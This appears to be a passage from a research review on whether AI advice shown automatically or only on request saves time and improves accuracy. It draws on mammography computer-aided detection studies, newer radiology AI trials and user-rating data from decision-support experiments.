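The times in this example are invented. A user takes 20 seconds to judge a case alone. If the advice is always shown, the user takes 14 seconds, working for 8 and reading the advice for 6. If the advice is shown only on request, the user first spends 2 seconds deciding whether to ask. Users who don't ask then work for the full 20 seconds, for a total of 22. Users who ask work for 10 seconds and read for 6, for a total of 18. If users ask on a quarter of cases, the average is 0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 18 = 21 seconds per case.

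The on-request display is therefore 7 seconds slower than the always-on one and a second slower than having no AI. The table shows whether changing a single input could make the on-request display as fast as the always-on one.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the two displays take equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Own work when the advice is always on screen | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Reading the advice, in both displays | 6 seconds | About 15 seconds |
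| Own work on cases where the user doesn't ask | 20 seconds | About 11 seconds |
| Deciding whether to ask | 2 seconds | None (19 seconds per case even at zero) |
| Request rate | 25% | None (18 seconds per case even at 100%) |

Whether always-on or on-request advice takes less time depends mainly on how much of their own work people drop once an answer is on the screen, and a faster button or more frequent requests can't reverse the order. People who check every case thoroughly anyway save little time with an always-on display, and reading a long explanation can use up that saving. An on-request display is meant to protect the work that people would otherwise drop, so a large time saving from always-on advice may be a warning sign that they are skipping it.

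The example assumes that the cases people ask about take as long as the rest, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose instead that three-quarters of cases take 15 seconds without advice and the rest take 35, which still averages 20. If people ask only about the slow cases, and asking still brings those down to 18 seconds, the on-request average is about 17 seconds. That is faster than working alone but slower than the always-on display.

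At 7 extra seconds per case, 100 cases take almost 12 minutes longer, so a display that raises accuracy by one percentage point adds about 12 minutes of work for each additional correct answer. That would be a small amount of time to spend on a correct cancer diagnosis but a lot for a correctly sorted photograph.

### Mammography software that answers a click

Some of the best measurements come from breast screening, where computer-aided detection software marks spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that may be cancer. Traditionally, radiologists see all the marks after they finish reading, to check for anything they overlooked. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) hid each mark until the reader clicked on that spot. If the software had flagged the spot, an outline appeared with a score for how likely it was to be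 cancer.

Four screening radiologists and five other trained readers judged 120 cases twice, once with the software and once without. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening. With the software, the share of cancers that readers found at false-alarm rates below 10% rose from 25.1% to 34.8%. The average time per case barely changed, rising from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds (p = 0.13).

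Individual readers varied much more than that. One slowed down by 28 seconds per case and another sped up by 17, and both found more cancers. The radiologists as a group went from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds, a significant increase (p = 0.02), but most of it came from one person who took 13 seconds longer. The share of cancers the radiologists found rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, a smaller gain than the other readers made.

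Readers clicked a lot, so the small effect on time is surprising. In an earlier conference report from the same group, Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues (2008) counted 13.6 clicks per case, yet cases took an average of 105 seconds without the software and 104 with it. If each click and glance took even a second, readers must have saved about as much time elsewhere. Asking may also take less effort here than in the invented example, because a reader who is already studying a spot only has to click on it.

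On average, readers also left about half of the software's 546 false marks hidden. They neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 marks that pointed to real cancers, so hiding the marks did little harm, at least with readers who clicked this often. The experiment didn't test displaying all the marks from the start, so it can't show whether that would have been faster.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared click-to-see marks with traditional prompts. Nine radiologists and three residents read 200 studies twice. Their score for finding cancers at low false-alarm rates was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with click-to-see marks (p = 0.009), while the prompts made no difference. Health Imaging reports that readers who did well unaided gained little or nothing. The abstract gives no reading times.

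*Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant in chest radiography* (Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues, 2011) describes a related experiment in which six non-radiologists read 223 chest X-rays. At low false-alarm rates, they did better when they could request a suspicion score for a spot than when they saw the spots the software rated most suspicious, without scores. This abstract doesn't report times either.

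Both comparisons favour asking more than the face and meal experiments do, but neither isolates the effect of asking, because in both only the people who clicked got scores. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes the mammography prompts as outlines without scores. Those prompts also appeared only after readers had recorded their findings, so they were closer to advice after a first answer than to an always-on display. A fair test would offer the same outlines and scores in both arms, automatically in one and after a click in the other.

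The word "concurrent" is also easy to misread in this field. Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues, in *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography*, use it for software that supports radiologists' decisions, in contrast to traditional prompts. A radiology paper on "concurrent" AI may therefore describe a tool that shows its findings only after a click.

### Reading times with newer AI

In the 2025 study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammography examinations with and without AI. The AI automatically showed a risk category for each examination, and radiologists could click a button to see markers on suspicious regions. With AI, their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

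Reading took 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.33), according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. But with AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the region containing the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that radiologists may have searched as usual at first, with the category in mind, and turned to the flagged regions only after clicking.

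Other recent experiments found that AI saved a lot of time, but they compared reading with AI to reading without it, so they don't show which way of displaying the advice saves time.

- In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, consultants went from 81.0 to 70.2 seconds per mammogram and junior residents from 70.0 to 50.1.
- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the average time to read a brain scan fell from 179.4 to 136.0 seconds. Inexperienced readers found every aneurysm, up from 69%, but they correctly cleared 66% of healthy patients instead of 81%, a drop that could be due to chance.
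- In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), the median time per case fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

In the ultrasound study, the average time fell from 28.0 to 9.5 seconds, a much larger drop than in the median, because a few cases took very long. The average is more useful for planning staffing because it determines how long a day's work takes, but a few interruptions can distort it. Samulski and colleagues dealt with this by excluding readings longer than five minutes, about 3% of the total. A team should report both the average and the median, along with any cut-off.

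In the Singapore study, AI saved more time on mammograms without cancer (18.0 seconds) than on those with it (11.1 seconds). *Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography with the Concurrent Use* (2020) similarly found that reading took about the same time or slightly less when the AI rated cancer as unlikely, and longer when it rated cancer as more likely. If much of the saving comes from reassurance on ordinary cases, an on-request display will lose most of it, because someone who sees nothing suspicious has little reason to ask for advice.

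### What the direct comparisons leave out

Neither of the main comparisons between on-request and always-on advice shows which is faster. Buçinca and colleagues report that their whole study took 15 minutes on average, but not how long people spent with each display. Kokje and colleagues must have recorded response times, since they excluded people who averaged less than a second per pair, but their main text doesn't compare the displays on speed. They suggest always-on advice for low-risk work where saving time matters more, which is reasonable but isn't a result of their experiments.

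The same recommendation seems sensible under a deadline. In the invented example, a 15-second limit would be long enough for the average case with the always-on display, but too short with the on-request display, whether or not users asked for the AI's advice. Those users would probably respond by asking sooner, after less thought, or by guessing.

Shaw and Nave's countdown experiment is the closest evidence, but no group in it saw the chatbot's answer automatically, so it can't show how much of the accuracy lost to the time limit people would have regained if the answer had always been displayed. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky's counting experiment also puts people under time pressure, but they have not yet published the results.

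### What users say about the displays

Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate each display on four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). As with accuracy, they pooled the ratings for the on-request display with those for the two other forcing designs.

| Statement, in short | No AI | Always-on designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
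| I trust this AI's suggestions | Not asked | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the complexity rating differed significantly between the always-on and forcing designs. People found the task equally difficult with both and liked both better than working without AI. The on-request display may have scored better than the average for the forcing designs, because one of the others made people wait 30 seconds on every question. If it had matched the always-on designs' 3.78 on the first statement, the other two would have had to average about 3.54 to produce the pooled 3.62. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but a gap that small would be hard to detect.

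Participants with a high need for cognition gained most from the forcing designs, but they trusted them less than the always-on designs (3.56 against 3.89) and were less inclined to use them often (3.44 against 3.75). Among other participants, neither rating differed detectably between the two kinds of design. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found hardest. The evidence is a set of correlations between ratings and performance, which may partly reflect differences between people, since someone who trusts the AI will both rate it highly and copy its mistakes, whatever the display. The difficulty ratings support this reading. Higher difficulty ratings were correlated with better performance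 when the AI was wrong, yet the two groups of designs had almost the same average difficulty rating. Over all cases, people performed equally well with both groups, so the advantage was limited to catching more of the AI's errors.

The mammography readers may be a counterexample. Samulski and colleagues write that radiologists responded very positively to the click-to-see system and preferred it to conventional prompts, and the radiologists also found more cancers with it than they did alone. However, the paper gives no ratings to support the claimed preference, and the radiologists were comparing the new system with their past experience of prompts. The software also marked about two false spots per normal image, so hiding its marks spared them a lot of clutter. A single suggestion beside a photograph of a meal is much less of a nuisance, so people may have less reason to want it hidden.

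None of the four statements was about control, although control is one of the main reasons for letting users decide when to see advice. A team that wants to measure it could ask users, after each display, to rate a statement such as "I decided how much the AI influenced my answers". Online participants usually earn a fixed fee, so a quicker display raises their hourly pay, and their liking for it may be weak evidence of what salaried staff would want.

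People also give up nothing when they rate a display. In a within-person experiment, the team can let everyone choose a display for a final block of cases, then compare each person's choice with their own accuracy and time in the earlier blocks. If people chose the always-on display after doing worse with it, that would be the clearest sign that preference is a poor guide to performance. Accuracy on 20 cases is a noisy measure of one person's performance, though, so only the pattern across many people would mean much.
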